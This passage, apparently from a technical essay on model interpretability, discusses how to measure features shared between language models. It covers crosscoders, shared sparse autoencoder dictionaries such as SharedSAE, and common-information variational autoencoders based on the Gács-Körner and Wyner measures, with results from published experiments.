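H(U|V) = 0.01 × h(0.1) + 0.99 × h(0.00101) = 0.016 bits.

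This is small, but U has only 0.081 bits of entropy, so V leaves a fifth of it unexplained. K is zero because every combination of active and inactive occurs. If a dictionary had 5,000 such pairs, all independent of each other, the uncertainty would add up to 80 bits per token.

The cosine of two feature directions doesn't determine how much uncertainty about U remains once V is known. If activations were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and each feature were active on the 1 per cent of tokens furthest along its direction, then with a cosine of 0.7 one feature would be active only about 27 per cent of the time that the other was. V would leave 88 per cent of U's entropy unexplained. Real activations are not Gaussian, and autoencoders tend to pick directions with rare, large values, so real pairs probably agree much more often. Measuring their agreement requires counting how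 often the two features are active together.

### One dictionary for several language models

Vectors from different language models may not have the same number of dimensions, so one can't compare their features directly by cosine similarity. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a decoder direction in each model, and the relative lengths of the two directions indicate whether the feature belongs to both models or mainly to one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained crosscoders on pairs such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

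A crosscoder's encoder takes both models' activations as input, so its features are functions of the pair (X,Y), and a "shared" feature may not be computable from X or Y alone. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares two separately trained models, finds that the standard training objective overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially.

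*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether each model can compute the features alone. It trains one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same feature numbering. Half of the time in training, the four models jointly select the active features, and otherwise a single model selects them. Each model's code must also reconstruct the other models' activations.

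Afterwards, each model can select features independently. Given the same piece of text, each model selected 128 features, and on average all four selected the same 59. The strength of a typical feature had a correlation of 0.785 between models, 1.8 times as high as for separate autoencoders with features matched afterwards. The shared dictionary explained about 97 per cent as much variance as the separate dictionaries did on average.

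A shared dictionary can explain much less of the variance when each model selects features alone. SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, explained 73 per cent when all four models selected features together, but 61 per cent when each selected alone. For Gemma, the figure dropped from 63 to 25 per cent.

Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training directly rewards some of the agreement they measure. This isn't a serious problem for finding common functions, since that requires searching for two functions that agree, and the search is fair if the agreement holds on new text. But a correlation of 0.785 is far from equality. For a feature that is either on or off, and on for 1 per cent of tokens, it would leave 36 per cent of the entropy unexplained. The models may also use the same feature differently, since a score for how well each feature steers a model's output had a correlation of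 only 0.48 between models.

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) translate several models' activations into one shared space and then train a single sparse autoencoder there. They could connect another model, OLMo, without retraining the autoencoder.

### Searching for a common variable directly

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, trained networks to look for a common variable from the start. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that turns an input into a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder that reconstructs the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Kleinman and colleagues give each of two views, x and y, a private code and add a common code W. Training minimizes the sum of

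- the error in reconstructing both views,
- λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q₁(w|x) and q₂(w|y), the distributions that the two encoders give for W, and
- a charge for the information in each code, with a higher rate for the private codes.

The higher rate favors putting shared information in W, and the divergence discourages putting private information there. Kleinman and colleagues prove that if the networks can express any function, the best solution separates the common part from the private parts.

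If W comes from the first encoder, Y adds nothing about W once X is known, so one of the two redundancy errors for a natural latent, I(W;Y|X), is zero. The other, I(W;X|Y), is the average divergence between q₁(w|x) and the true distribution of W given y. Replacing that true distribution with the second encoder's estimate cannot lower the average divergence, so the second term, which λ multiplies, is an upper bound on this error. The objective does not limit the mediation error, so W may leave a lot of dependence between the views unexplained.

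If the divergence is exactly zero and the views have finitely many values, W contains no information about the views beyond the component label. Kleinman and colleagues note that zero divergence also makes the mean of W's distribution a deterministic function of either view. But with a finite λ, training can produce a W that the views only nearly share, such as a bit sent over an almost noiseless line.

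The method was tested on pairs of computer-generated images of an object in a room. The images in each pair had the same object shape, size and viewing angle, but independent colours for the floor, the wall and the object. The table shows how many bits of information about each property a classifier could extract from the codes.

| Property | Entropy | Common code | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|
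| Size | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Each of the three colours | 3.32 | about 0 | 3.31 |

The method separated the shared properties from the private ones almost perfectly, without any labels. But K for these pairs is 8.9 bits, and the method's estimate of the information in the common code was 15.0 bits. Kleinman and colleagues warn that this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true value. In another test, each pair showed two handwritten digits of the same class, rotated independently, and the common code captured the digit while the private codes captured the rotation. Pairs of video frames shared less as the time between them increased, apart from a rise at the last frame.

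*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* describes a related method by Zhang and colleagues for more than two views. The method requires the common part to be a function of each view, and the private parts to be independent of the common part and of each other.

*Wyner VAE* (Ryu, Choi and colleagues, 2019) bases a learning method on Wyner's measure instead. In its example, Alice has a photograph of a child and describes it to Bob, who has to draw the child as an adult. Her description should contain only what the two pictures have in common, and Bob supplies the other details at random. The model generates x and y from a shared code W and separate private noise for each, so x and y are independent given W. Training minimizes the mismatch with the real data plus λ times I(X,Y;W), which limits how much information W carries about the pair.

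Ryu and colleagues learn W with a joint encoder that reads both x and y, then train a separate encoder for when only one of the two is available. W is a mediator, and neither observer needs to be able to recover its value. For the noisy telephone line, an ideal version of this method would find the hidden fair bit, whereas the Gács–Körner method with its constraint enforced exactly would find only a constant. Ryu and colleagues used the model to generate images, for example by combining the content of one picture with the style of another.

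Computing C exactly is NP-hard in general, so such methods have to approximate. *Efficient Solvers for Wyner Common Information with Application to Multi-Modal Clustering* (2024) offers two approaches. One enforces independence given W but allows some mismatch with the data's distribution, and the other matches the distribution but allows some dependence given W. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that X can be replaced with any function of X that keeps all its information about Y, and likewise for Y, without changing K or C. This could make either search smaller. For two networks, it would mean discarding activations that carry no information about the other network before looking for a shared variable.

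No published study appears to have applied either method to two trained language models. Kleinman and colleagues used images and short videos, and Ryu and colleagues used artificial data and images. If two language models read the same text, a search with unrestricted encoders would trivially return that text, so the encoders would have to be simple. Ognev and colleagues' encoders meet this condition, since each applies a single matrix and keeps only the largest entries. The search would be less trivial for an image network and a text network, whose inputs differ.
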